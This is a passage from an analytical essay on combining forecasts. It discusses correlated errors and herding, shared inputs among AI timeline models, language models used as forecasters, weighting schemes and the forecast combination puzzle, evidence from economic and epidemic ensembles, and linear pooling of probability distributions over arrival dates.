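Each eigenvalue measures how much of the models' combined error follows one pattern. If all models make the same error, a single eigenvalue accounts for all of it and the effective number is 1. If their errors are uncorrelated, all eigenvalues are equal and the effective number is n.

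This formula gives higher effective numbers than Goerss and Sampson's. When every pair of models has the same correlation r, it simplifies to n/(1 + (n − 1)r²). For 24 models with an effective number of 3.5, r is about 0.5. With that correlation, Goerss and Sampson's formula gives 1.9, which is the relevant figure for the accuracy of an average.

Pennell and Reichler also calculated the effective number of models after removing the error pattern common to all of them, and got 7.5 to 9. This method helps identify closely related models, but the result overstates the benefit of averaging, because averaging doesn't remove the common error.

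### Herding among economists

Models with separate origins can become less independent if forecasters copy one another. Every month since 1976, the *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* newsletter has published the forecasts of about 50 named professional economists, along with the average. *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?* (Ferderer and Freedman, 2016) compared the forecasts for two periods. These are the results for forecasts of American economic growth made 18 months before the end of the year being forecast.

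| | 1977–1993 | 1994–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the forecasts | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Mean error of the average (percentage points) | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| Mean error of repeating last year's growth rate | 2.08 | 1.51 |
| Squared error of the average, as a share of the members' | 46% | 71% |
| Years when growth fell outside the whole panel's range | 2 of 17 | 9 of 18 |

The naive forecast's error shrank, which shows that the economy became easier to predict. The economists also agreed much more closely, but their average became slightly less accurate. The effective number of forecasters, estimated roughly as the inverse of the share in the fourth row, fell from 2.2 to 1.4.

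In half the years after 1993, the panel's forecasts were all too high or all too low, so their average could not be more accurate than the closest forecast. The 18-month forecasts agreed most closely for 2008, when the whole panel failed to foresee the recession, so their agreement was not a reliable sign of certainty.

Ferderer and Freedman suggest several causes. Cheap computers made models easier to share, and one forecasting firm gave clients a copy of its model and encouraged them to start from the firm's forecast or the Blue Chip average. The firm then won the panel's accuracy prize twice in three years, which may have attracted more imitators. The prize also lost value over time, so forecasters had less to gain from standing out. The newsletter advertised that its average beat most of the individual forecasters, which gave them a reason to move towards it, so the success of a combination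 can weaken it.

The evidence for herding is only suggestive, because the increase in the average's error was not statistically significant and the evidence about causes is largely anecdotal. The fall in disagreement is much clearer. The variance of the forecasts fell by 70 per cent, while the error of the naive forecast fell by only 27 per cent, so a calmer economy probably does not explain all of the drop in disagreement.

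### What AI forecasts share

Some AI forecasting models also share methods or are derived from one another. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE both simulate how AI could speed up its own development. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), their method for estimating the training compute that advanced AI needs comes from biological anchors. METR describes its eight-parameter timeline model as a simplified version of the AI Futures simulation.

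The table shows which inputs some of the main forecasts use, based on their documentation.

| Forecast | METR's measurements | Compute requirement from biological anchors | Projected growth in compute | AI speeds up AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon trend | Yes | No | Only implicitly | Only implicitly |
| AI Futures simulation, December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Futures simulation, November 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
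| Biological anchors | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GATE | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Semi-informative priors, counting calendar years | No | No | No | No |

A trend line includes an input "only implicitly" when it has no separate term for the input but assumes that the input's effect on progress will continue. The November 2026 simulation uses the METR measurement as its estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, while the 2025 version used time horizons.

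The forecasts in the biological anchors family share an estimate of how much compute is needed, and the forecasts in the first three rows all use METR as a source. Most of the forecasts also assume that more compute will keep producing more capable AI. The calendar-year version of semi-informative priors uses none of these inputs, which makes it the most independent forecast in the table. But it leaves out everything AI systems have achieved, so its errors may be large as well as different from those of the other forecasts.

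The forecasters belong to a small community. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, when he published his takeoff model, and Epoch AI programmed it and ran the simulations, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch AI also publishes estimates of training compute and the capabilities index that the AI Futures team extrapolated in November 2026. According to METR, the researcher behind its simpler model had already summarized the AI Futures simulation on LessWrong. These forecasters can see one another's dates before settling on their own, as the Blue Chip economists could, so they could be herding, although their forecasts may also move together because they are responding to the same evidence.

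A change in METR's data in early 2026 shows how a shared input can affect several forecasts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks, switched to different testing software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 AI systems. The AI Futures Project adopted the new version, added newly tested systems and revised some of its own estimates. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* used the same revision to argue for a median of three years until artificial general intelligence.

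The new task set was only one reason the AI Futures dates changed, and its separate effect is unclear. Still, anyone who treated the AI Futures update and the LessWrong post as independent evidence of faster progress would have counted METR's revision twice.

### Shared data and shared assumptions

Using the same data does no harm if the data are correct. Two models that rely on an accurate measurement will agree more closely, but the measurement adds nothing to their errors. Their errors are correlated to the extent that they come from shared mistakes.

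Suppose two models each have a typical error of 5 years. Mistakes in their shared inputs contribute 3 years and each model's separate mistakes contribute 4, which combine to 5 because 3² + 4² = 5². The correlation between the models' errors is the fraction of the squared error that comes from the shared inputs, 9/25, or 0.36. If the shared inputs contribute 4 years and the separate mistakes 3, the correlation is 16/25, or 0.64.

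New measurements can correct errors in shared data, but a shared assumption may go untested until the event itself. Suppose advanced AI needs only a thousandth of the compute that biological anchors suggest. If effective compute grows 5.6-fold a year, as in the earlier example, the biological anchors forecast will be four years too late. Davidson's takeoff model and GATE will be biased in the same direction, though by different amounts because they let AI change the rate of progress.

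Models can agree because they share a bias or because they share knowledge, and agreement alone doesn't show which. Merrifield and colleagues describe this problem in an early method for weighting climate models. The method used the same variables to judge models' accuracy and independence, so critics worried that it would give good models less weight for agreeing on the right answer. A later version used separate variables for each. AI forecasters face a similar risk if they treat two forecasts as duplicates just because their dates are close.

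### Language models as forecasters

Forecasters can also ask language models for probabilities. These models have answered hundreds of questions with known outcomes, so researchers can measure the correlation between different models' errors.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to three systems from different companies: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between two systems' errors was 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also gave "yes" too high a probability on average. Some outcomes may have been in the systems' training data, but the correlation was still 0.78 when the questions most likely to be affected were excluded.

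Part of this correlation comes from events being unpredictable rather than from shared mistakes. Two forecasters who give every question a 50 per cent chance always err by the same amount in the same direction, even if half the events happen and nobody could have known which. Averaging cannot remove this uncertainty either, so the low effective number is still the right guide to how much a combination will gain.

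Spiro also looked for signs that people had started copying the language models. After ChatGPT's release, Metaculus forecasts moved somewhat towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the actual outcomes, which could explain the shift. The test would probably have missed a small effect.

Some systems add more to a combination than others. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested five systems on 113 Metaculus questions and tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among them. The best combination used four of the systems. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy, but leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could largely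 replace the other. The researchers chose and scored the best combination on the same questions, so its advantage may be smaller on new ones.

Douven (2026) points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that forecasts can be far apart and still err in the same direction, so disagreement between them is not a reliable measure of independence. Douven trained a statistical method to combine 15 language models on resolved questions from the prediction market Manifold, then tested it on 94 newer questions. The weights it learned had a correlation of 0.48 with how independent each model's errors were, and almost none with the model's accuracy. The combination had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain average (lower is better). But always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, so the method mostly made up for poor forecasts.

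*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a simulated prediction market with ten language-model traders. The traders were wrong 44 per cent of the time, and they tended to be right together on easy questions and wrong together on hard ones. If their errors had been independent, all ten would have been right, or all ten wrong, on only about one question in 300, but this happened much more often.

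More accurate models may be less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying design. Replacing a combination's weaker members with better ones could therefore make the typical member more accurate but reduce the gain from averaging.

The newest and largest test used estimates of existing quantities, not forecasts. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) analysed 2.5 million answers that 15 fairly small language models gave to 529 questions. Thirty answers from the same model were worth 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models would be worth 1.65. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 per cent compared with using each model separately,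 but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

As with the Blue Chip economists, closer agreement among copies of a model did not mean greater accuracy. When the copies saw one another's answers and could revise their own over three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93 per cent, but their shared error hardly changed.

### Estimating independence without outcomes

Forecasters cannot calculate error correlations for arrival dates because they do not know the errors. They can instead measure how similar their answers are. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), 16 language models judged 15 cases with no single correct answer, and the similarity of their answers gave an effective number of 1.69, compared with 1.43 for one model run repeatedly. This method needs many answers from each forecaster, whereas a timeline model may produce only one distribution of dates. It also cannot show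 whether the answers are similar because they are right.

A better approach for timeline models is to change their shared inputs and see which forecasts move together. The forecaster lists the inputs and estimates how wrong each could plausibly be. The forecaster then changes one input by that amount in every model that uses it, keeps everything else the same, and records how far each forecast date moves. The table shows invented results for three models.

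| Source of error | Trend model A | Simulation B | Compute model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured AI progress is slower | 3 years later | 4 years later | No change |
| Compute grows more slowly | No change | 2 years later | 6 years later |
| Typical error from all other sources | 4 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Typical total error | 5 years | 6 years | 10 years |

If the sources of error are independent, each total is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers above it. For model B, that is √(16 + 4 + 16) = 6. You get the correlation between two models' errors by multiplying their shifts for each shared input, adding the products and dividing by the product of their total errors. For A and B, this is (3 × 4)/(5 × 6), or 0.40. For B and C it is (2 × 6)/(6 × 10), or 0.20, and for A and C it is zero.

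The average of the three then has an expected typical error of 4.8 years, compared with 5 for model A alone. Treating the models as independent would give 4.2 years, which makes the average look much better than it is. Averaging only A and B gives 4.6 years, so model C is inaccurate enough that including it makes an equal-weight average worse, even though its errors are uncorrelated with A's.

The third row of the table is a guess. The test can also miss assumptions that no model includes as an adjustable input. Suppose none of the three models accounts for a deliberate slowdown in AI development, and uncertainty about a slowdown adds a shared error of typically 5 years to each. The correlation between A and B would rise from 0.40 to 0.67, and the correlation between A and C would rise from zero to 0.32. Forecasters should also list the factors that all the models leave out.

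In real AI forecasting models, a good assumption to test first is whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing it can move the AI Futures simulation's date for an automated coder by two decades, but it would not move the biological anchors model's date, because that model has no such input. An error in this assumption would therefore affect only one of the two forecasts, although they could still share errors in projected compute.

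The test needs care with complicated models, because a numerical failure could look like a strong dependence on an input. In its documentation for GATE, Epoch AI warns that the program can fail to find the correct solution for some settings, and recommends changing the inputs slightly to check whether the result jumps.

Another check is to replace an input with a different kind of evidence. When Lifland and colleagues added coding uplift and revenue to their simulation in August 2026, as alternatives to METR's time horizons, their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier. This suggests that the dates did not depend entirely on the time-horizon data. But the same team made both versions, kept much of the simulation and knew the previous forecasts, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a similar result from an independent group would be.

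## How to choose the weights

The best weights for a combination depend on the size of each model's typical errors and the correlation between those errors, which forecasters can only estimate from past outcomes. A combination with estimated weights is often less accurate than a plain average.

### The forecast combination puzzle

The economists Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. They had compared many weighting schemes, and the best were often those that made little or no use of past data, according to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017). Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, put the blame on errors in the estimated weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out how much these errors cost. For two unbiased forecasts and a weight estimated independently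 of them,

mean squared error = mean squared error at the average weight + variance of the weight × variance of the difference between the forecasts

The average weight is the mean of the estimates we would get from many sets of past data. The last term is the error added by estimating the weights.

Suppose model A has a typical error of 4 years and model B 4.4 years, and their errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The best weight for B is then 41 per cent. A forecaster who estimates this weight from ten past outcomes will typically be off by 30 percentage points, so an estimate of 10 or 70 per cent would not be unusual.

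| Weights | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights, known exactly | 13.1 | 3.62 years |
| Equal weights | 13.2 | 3.64 years |
| Best weights, estimated from ten outcomes | 14.7 | 3.84 years |

Knowing the best weights would reduce the mean squared error by only 0.16 compared with equal weights, but having to estimate them adds 1.6, about ten times as much.

Under these assumptions, estimating the weight from n outcomes raises the mean squared error of the best combination by a fraction 1/(n − 2), which is one-eighth for ten outcomes. In this example, the forecaster would need 85 outcomes for the estimated weights to beat equal ones. If B's typical error were 6 years, equal weights would be much further from the best ones, and seven outcomes would be enough. Even then, with ten outcomes, the combination's typical error would be 4.2 years, which is worse than the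 4 years for model A alone.

Claeskens and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 30 past observations. Compared with using equal weights, estimating the best weights increased the error variance by 3 to 4 per cent when the two forecasts were about equally accurate, and reduced it by up to about 15 per cent when the best weight was far from one half.

Noisy estimates may not fully explain why fitted weights fail. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* also cites evidence that weights fitted to past data can fail when the process behind the data changes. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the usual way of producing combinations weakens the tests that compare them, so a better weighting scheme may not show a significant advantage. They recommend estimating the combination more efficiently. More sophisticated methods may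 still gain little, though. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network trained to combine two kinds of time-series forecast beat their equal-weight average in only about 49 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

### Weighting methods

Equal weights can be set without data on past outcomes. They are the best choice if the members are equally accurate and every pair's errors are equally correlated. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives similar conditions for probability forecasts, and argues that equal accuracy is a plausible default when the forecaster is unsure which members are better.

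The main weakness of a plain average is that one extreme forecast can move it a long way. If five models predict 2029, 2031, 2032, 2036 and 2077, their mean is 2041, later than four of the five. The median is 2032. A trimmed mean, which drops the earliest and latest dates before averaging, gives 2033. Both limit the influence of an extreme forecast, though that forecast is sometimes right. Wang and colleagues found no agreement in the literature on whether the mean or the median is more accurate, but one study they reviewed favoured trimmed means when forecasts vary widely.

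Inverse-error weighting makes each model's weight proportional to one divided by the mean squared error of its past forecasts, and ignores correlations between the models' errors. A model with typical errors of 4 years therefore gets four times the weight of one with typical errors of 8 years. Bates and Granger proposed this method in 1969, and larger studies later found that ignoring the correlations worked better than estimating them. Smith and Wallis's simulations also support ignoring them.

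Shrinkage moves the estimated weights part of the way towards equal weights. If a model's estimated weight is 10 per cent and equal weighting would give it 50 per cent, shrinking halfway gives 30 per cent. Shrinkage should be stronger when the forecaster has less data.

The table compares these methods for two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. The last three columns use ten past outcomes.

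| Typical errors of the two models | Equal weights | Estimated best weights | Inverse-error weights | Halfway between equal and estimated best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4.4 years | 3.6 years | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 4 and 6 years | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 and 8 years | 5.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

Inverse-error weights and shrinkage perform close to the best method in every row, so they are sensible choices for a forecaster who has a short record and doesn't know how much the models differ.

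Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the true one. The forecaster starts with a prior probability for each model and multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to each observed outcome. The weights therefore reflect how well the models predicted past data, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains. But the method assumes that one of the models is true, so with enough data nearly all the weight goes to a single model, even if all of them are wrong and a mixture would forecast better.

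Stacking instead chooses the weights that would have made the combination score best on past outcomes. Suppose two kinds of event alternate. Model A gives the actual outcome a probability of 90 per cent in the first kind and 30 per cent in the second, while model B gives it 40 and 60 per cent. Over each pair of events, A's probabilities multiply to 0.27 and B's to 0.24, so the odds that A rather than B is the true model rise by a factor of 1.125.

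| Past outcomes | A's weight, Bayesian model averaging | A's weight, stacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – |
| 20 | 76% | 60% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 60% |

With a weight of 60 per cent for model A, the combination's probabilities multiply to 0.294 per pair, which is better than either model alone. Equal weights are almost as good here, at 0.2925. Stacking avoids the drift to one model, but forecasters still have to estimate its weights from past outcomes, and with few outcomes those estimates will be noisy too.

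### The M4 competition

The M4 competition of 2018 tested forecasting methods on 100,000 time series, mostly from business and economics. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. But the winner was a hybrid that joined exponential smoothing, a standard statistical technique, with a neural network. It was nearly 10 per cent more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, an average of three simple methods.

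The runner-up set its combination weights with a machine-learning algorithm. The algorithm learned which methods suited which kinds of data from a very large number of series, so it did not have to estimate weights from a few outcomes of a single series. Simple combinations also did well. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series and that the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts.

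### Epidemic forecasts

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub is a harder test because its models had to predict a changing epidemic in real time. From April 2020, research teams submitted weekly forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead, and the Hub combined them into what epidemiologists call an ensemble. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 28 models, including the ensemble, over 79 weeks. They scored each model with the weighted interval score, which approximates the continuous ranked probability score, and divided the result by the score of a baseline that predicted weekly deaths would stay at their latest level.

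The ensemble had the lowest relative score, 0.61, which means 39 per cent less error than the baseline. The next two models scored 0.63 and 0.64, so the ensemble beat the best model in hindsight by only about 3 per cent. It was the only model to rank in the top half for more than 75 per cent of the outcomes it forecast, but it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. Every model was the most accurate for some outcomes. Some often ranked near the top and often near the bottom because they made overconfident forecasts that were either very close or far off.

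These unstable rankings made it hard to learn weights from past scores. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, compared equal weights with "trained" ensembles, which gave more weight to recently accurate models. Each week they scored the models over the previous 12 weeks, kept the best ten and set

weight proportional to exp(−θ × relative score)

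At θ = 0, all ten models get the same weight. At θ = 5, a model with a relative score of 0.6 gets 4.5 times the weight of one with 0.9. The researchers chose the θ that would have worked best over the same 12 weeks.

| Test | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| United States, development period to April 2021 | Trained better | Trained better |
| United States, May 2021 to March 2022 | Trained better | Equal weights better |
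| Europe, May 2021 to March 2022 | Equal weights better | Equal weights better |

The researchers fixed their methods before the second and third tests, so those tests are stronger evidence than the first. For American deaths, a few models were consistently good, and training the ensemble identified them. Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow reported cases by some weeks, while cases have no comparable early signal. In Europe, many teams covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best models left some countries with very few models.

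Forecasts of American COVID-19 cases show how weights based on recent accuracy can fail. In July 2021, a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It then predicted continued growth as the wave began to fade, and within weeks it had the worst score. The trained ensemble raised the model's weight just as its accuracy fell sharply. Much the same happened with another model in the Omicron wave. AI forecasters could make this mistake if they shift their weights to whichever model best predicted the latest acceleration.

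A median was usually more accurate than a mean, often by a large margin, because some teams occasionally submitted very inaccurate numbers. When the researchers later reran the case forecasts with a cap on any one model's weight, the scores were much better, and the best caps were around 20 to 30 per cent. The Hub adopted a 30 per cent cap in January 2022.

No weighting scheme helps much when all the models fail to predict the same change in trend. Cramer and colleagues found that the models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. For cases, *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95 per cent intervals during the growth phases of three waves. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped publishing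 case forecasts in December 2021. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* also reports forecasts that were too low at the start of waves and too high at their peaks.

The newest comparison, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026), applied six trained ensembles to three seasons of American influenza hospital admissions. Each ensemble used either a median or a mean, and set its weights from the previous two, four or six weeks. The table gives their national scores relative to the equal-weight median. A score below 1 means the trained ensemble was better.

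| Trained ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In each of the three seasons, at least one trained ensemble beat equal weights, but none did so in all three. The best scheme of 2023–24 was the worst of 2024–25, and the best scheme of 2024–25 had more than twice the error of equal weights in 2022–23. Choosing a weighting scheme is therefore as hard as choosing a model in advance. Training worked more reliably for individual states, where both two-week schemes beat equal weights every season, by 2 to 13 per cent. Frutos and colleagues still lean towards using the equal-weight median until one trained scheme proves consistently better.

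The influenza ensemble also doesn't always beat its best member. It ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. In 2024–25 the best individual model, PSI-PROF, scored 128.6 against the ensemble's 140.8 (lower is better), according to Delphi's *season summary 2025*. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) instead reports that Influpaint won that season. Influpaint had ranked 24th of 27 the season before, so a forecaster who relied on that record would have given it almost no weight, but its developers had since improved it.

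An AI-written model may have outperformed the COVID-19 ensemble. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that wrote and selected programs to forecast hospital admissions. Its average score over the 2024–25 season was 26, compared with 29 for the Hub's ensemble (lower is better). But the system was tested retrospectively on data available in May 2025, while the ensemble forecast live. Health authorities often revise their numbers, and Ray and colleagues warn that using revised data can give a method a substantial advantage. Ten of the 14 programs that beat the ensemble in a shorter test were recombinations of existing methods.

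### Weights for AI timelines

Hurricane forecasters can weight the models in HCCA by past performance because every season gives them many outcomes. No forecast of transformative AI has an outcome yet, so AI forecasters have to set the weights from intermediate predictions, backtests or judgement.

Intermediate predictions are a timeline model's predictions about what happens before the final event, such as next year's training compute or time horizon. The table weights three of METR's trend lines, in which the time horizon doubles every 196, 131 and 89 days, each extended for a year from the horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. By November 2026, METR had measured horizons of up to 27 hours, but on a new set of harder tasks. The third column gives the inverse-error weights if the predictions should be compared with 27 hours. The fourth gives the weights if the same AI systems would have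 reached 54 hours on the old tasks. Errors are in the logarithm of the horizon.

| Doubling time | Prediction for November 2026 | Weight if the outcome is 27 hours | Weight if the outcome is 54 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 19 hours | 43% | 8% |
| 131 days | 37 hours | 53% | 59% |
| 89 days | 91 hours | 3% | 33% |

The fastest trend gets almost no weight or a third of the total, depending on how the two task sets compare. The 54 hours is an assumption, but the example shows that a single outcome is weak evidence for choosing weights. A forecaster with one or two such results should keep the weights close to equal.

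Backtests can provide more outcomes. The forecaster gives a model only the data from before some past date, has it predict the following years and scores the result. AI data go back only a few years, and the period from 2019 to 2026 has room for just two three-year forecasts that don't overlap. The test should use the figures that were available at the time, since METR has revised its estimates of older systems. The designer's knowledge of what happened is harder to remove. Someone who builds a simulation in 2026 already knows that progress sped up, and may choose its structure accordingly. If so, its backtest score partly reflects that knowledge. A simulation with 33 adjustable inputs can also be made to fit the past in many ways.

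Forecasters can use judgement to fill the gap, as long as they state it explicitly and revise it in light of evidence. In a method that Wang and colleagues trace to Bunn (1975), each weight is the probability that a model will be the most accurate on a given occasion. Suppose a forecaster initially gives model A 60 per cent and model B 40 per cent, and counts this belief as equivalent to ten past outcomes. If B is more accurate on the next three occasions, its weight rises to (4 + 3)/(10 + 3), or 54 per cent. Forecasters should set the initial weights before they see the models' dates, so that they don't favour a model for giving the answer they expected.

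Forecasters also need to decide whether to give equal weight to each forecast or to each family of forecasts. If they combine a time-horizon trend with the three forecasts that share the compute requirement from biological anchors, weighting each forecast equally gives those three 75 per cent of the total weight. Weighting each family equally reduces this to 50 per cent. Ray and colleagues suggest a similar approach for epidemic models, in which forecasters group similar forecasts and use one summary from each group.

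A model's near-term accuracy may not carry over to long-range forecasts. In the earlier example, one time-horizon model has steady six-month doublings, while the other's doublings start at six months and get 10 per cent shorter each time. The first two doublings take 12 months in one model and 11.4 in the other, a difference too small for METR's measurements to detect. After a year, the two models would score equally well, although their dates for the tenth doubling are almost two years apart. Even for hurricanes, GDMI was well ahead of HCCA on three-day forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025 but slightly behind on five-day forecasts.

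Near-term results are still informative when they test something the long-range forecast depends on. A model that overestimates today's growth in compute will probably also overestimate compute in 2035. Forecasters can also look for predictions on which the models already disagree. How much AI speeds up AI research is a better test than next year's time horizon, because it bears directly on whether doublings will keep getting faster. The AI Futures simulation had assigned a very low probability to the speed-up its developers inferred in November 2026, which is a good reason to lower the simulation's weight.

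Forecasters can allow for a partial link between near-term and long-range accuracy by making each weight proportional to

1 / (mean squared error)^k

Stock and Watson weighted each model by the inverse of its mean squared error raised to the power k, and used different values of k. Suppose one model's near-term mean squared error is four times another's. The better model gets 80 per cent of the weight at k = 1, 67 per cent at k = 0.5, and 50 per cent at k = 0. A forecaster might use k = 1 for next year's benchmark scores and a value nearer zero for the arrival of transformative AI. No timeline model has a long-range record from which to estimate k, so for now forecasters must use their judgement to choose it.

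## How to combine probability distributions over arrival dates

After choosing the weights, forecasters have to decide what to average. A timeline forecast usually gives a probability for every possible date, so they can average the probabilities, the odds or the dates, and each choice gives a different answer.

Three forecasts from Epoch AI's 2023 review show how much the choice of rule matters. The probability of advanced AI by 2050 was 47 per cent according to biological anchors (median 2052), 11 per cent according to semi-informative priors (median after 2100) and 60 per cent according to Samotsvety (median 2043). With equal weights, the three basic rules give combined probabilities of 39, 35 and about 18 per cent.

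### Making the forecasts comparable

Forecasters need to check that forecasts are about the same event before averaging them. Biological anchors predicts transformative AI, Samotsvety predicted an AI system that passes a demanding Turing test, and the AI Futures Project predicts an automated coder. The AI Impacts survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI combined forecasts that used different definitions and warned readers to treat the results with extra caution.

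If one event has to come before another, the later event can't be more likely than the earlier one to have happened by any given date. Converting a forecast of one into a forecast of the other requires an estimate of the gap between them. For example, a forecaster might give an automated coder a 30 per cent chance of arriving in 2028, 30 per cent in 2030 and 40 per cent after 2032, and expect transformative AI to follow after either two years or six, with equal probability. Transformative AI then arrives by the end of 2032 only if the coder arrives in 2028 or 2030 and the gap is two years. This has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for an automated coder by the same date.

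Old forecasts also put some probability on dates that have already passed. If the event has not happened, the remaining probability has to be rescaled. Writing F(t) for the probability that the event happens by date t,

new probability by t = (F(t) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now))

Samotsvety forecast a 10 per cent chance by 2024 and 28 per cent by 2030, which implies about 19 per cent by the start of 2027. If the event has not happened by then, the chance by 2050 falls from 60 per cent to (60 − 19)/(100 − 19), or 51 per cent, and the median moves from 2043 to about 2050. This correction ignores how quickly AI has improved since the forecast, so a new forecast is much better than a corrected old one.

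The weights may also need correcting if the event has not happened yet. Suppose two forecasts started with equal weights, and one gave a 40 per cent chance that the event would have happened by now while the other gave 10 per cent. They therefore gave 60 and 90 per cent chances that it would not have happened. If the weights represent the probability that each forecast is right, they should now be in the ratio 60 to 90, which makes them 40 per cent and 60 per cent.

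Finally, the event may never happen. If Samotsvety's forecast assumed that it would happen eventually, adding a 10 per cent chance of "never" would multiply every probability by 0.9 and move the median from 2043 to 2047. Forecasters should first check whether a forecast already includes this possibility. Semi-informative priors leaves 80 per cent of the probability for dates after 2100 or never. Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution to each forecast, which assigns all the probability to future dates, so its combined forecasts assume that advanced AI will eventually arrive.

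Some forecasts are also conditional. The AI Futures forecasts for 2027, for example, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60 per cent without a slowdown, and a slowdown that would rule it out has a 20 per cent chance of happening, the unconditional probability is 48 per cent.

### The linear pool

The simplest rule is to average the members' probabilities for each date. Statisticians call this a linear pool:

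F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is member i's probability that the event happens by date t, and the weights w add up to one. In the example, the linear pool gives a probability of (47 + 11 + 60)/3, or 39 per cent, by 2050. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has published equal-weight linear pools of economists' forecasts since 1968, according to *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics* (Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018).

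A linear pool's logarithmic score is never worse than the average of its members' scores. The score is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The pool's probability is the arithmetic mean of its members' probabilities, while their average penalty is minus the logarithm of the geometric mean. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean, so the pool's penalty is never larger than the average penalty. If advanced AI arrives by 2050, the three members' penalties are 0.76, 2.21 and 0.51, with an average of 1.16, and the pool's penalty is 0.93, although Samotsvety's forecast would still have done better than the pool.

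The linear pool is usually more spread out than its members, because it includes their disagreement as well as their separate uncertainty:

variance of the pool = mean variance of the members + spread of their mean dates

The spread is again the mean squared distance from the average. Suppose two forecasts have mean dates of 2035 and 2055, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The variance of the pool is each forecast's own variance of 25 plus the spread of 100 between their means, so its standard deviation is 11.2 years. Wang and colleagues point out that choosing forecasts that disagree can therefore help a point forecast but harm a probability forecast.

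Whether the extra width is a problem depends on how well calibrated the members are. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that, for example, 70 per cent of events given a 70 per cent chance happen. A linear pool of calibrated forecasts that disagree is too wide. If the members are overconfident, the extra width can make the pool better calibrated than they are, although Wang and colleagues note that the pool may stay overconfident if the members hardly disagree. Nobody can check the calibration of forecasts of transformative AI yet, but the AI Futures simulation matched the speed-up of November 2026 poorly, which suggests that at least one of these models was overconfident.

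### The logarithmic pool

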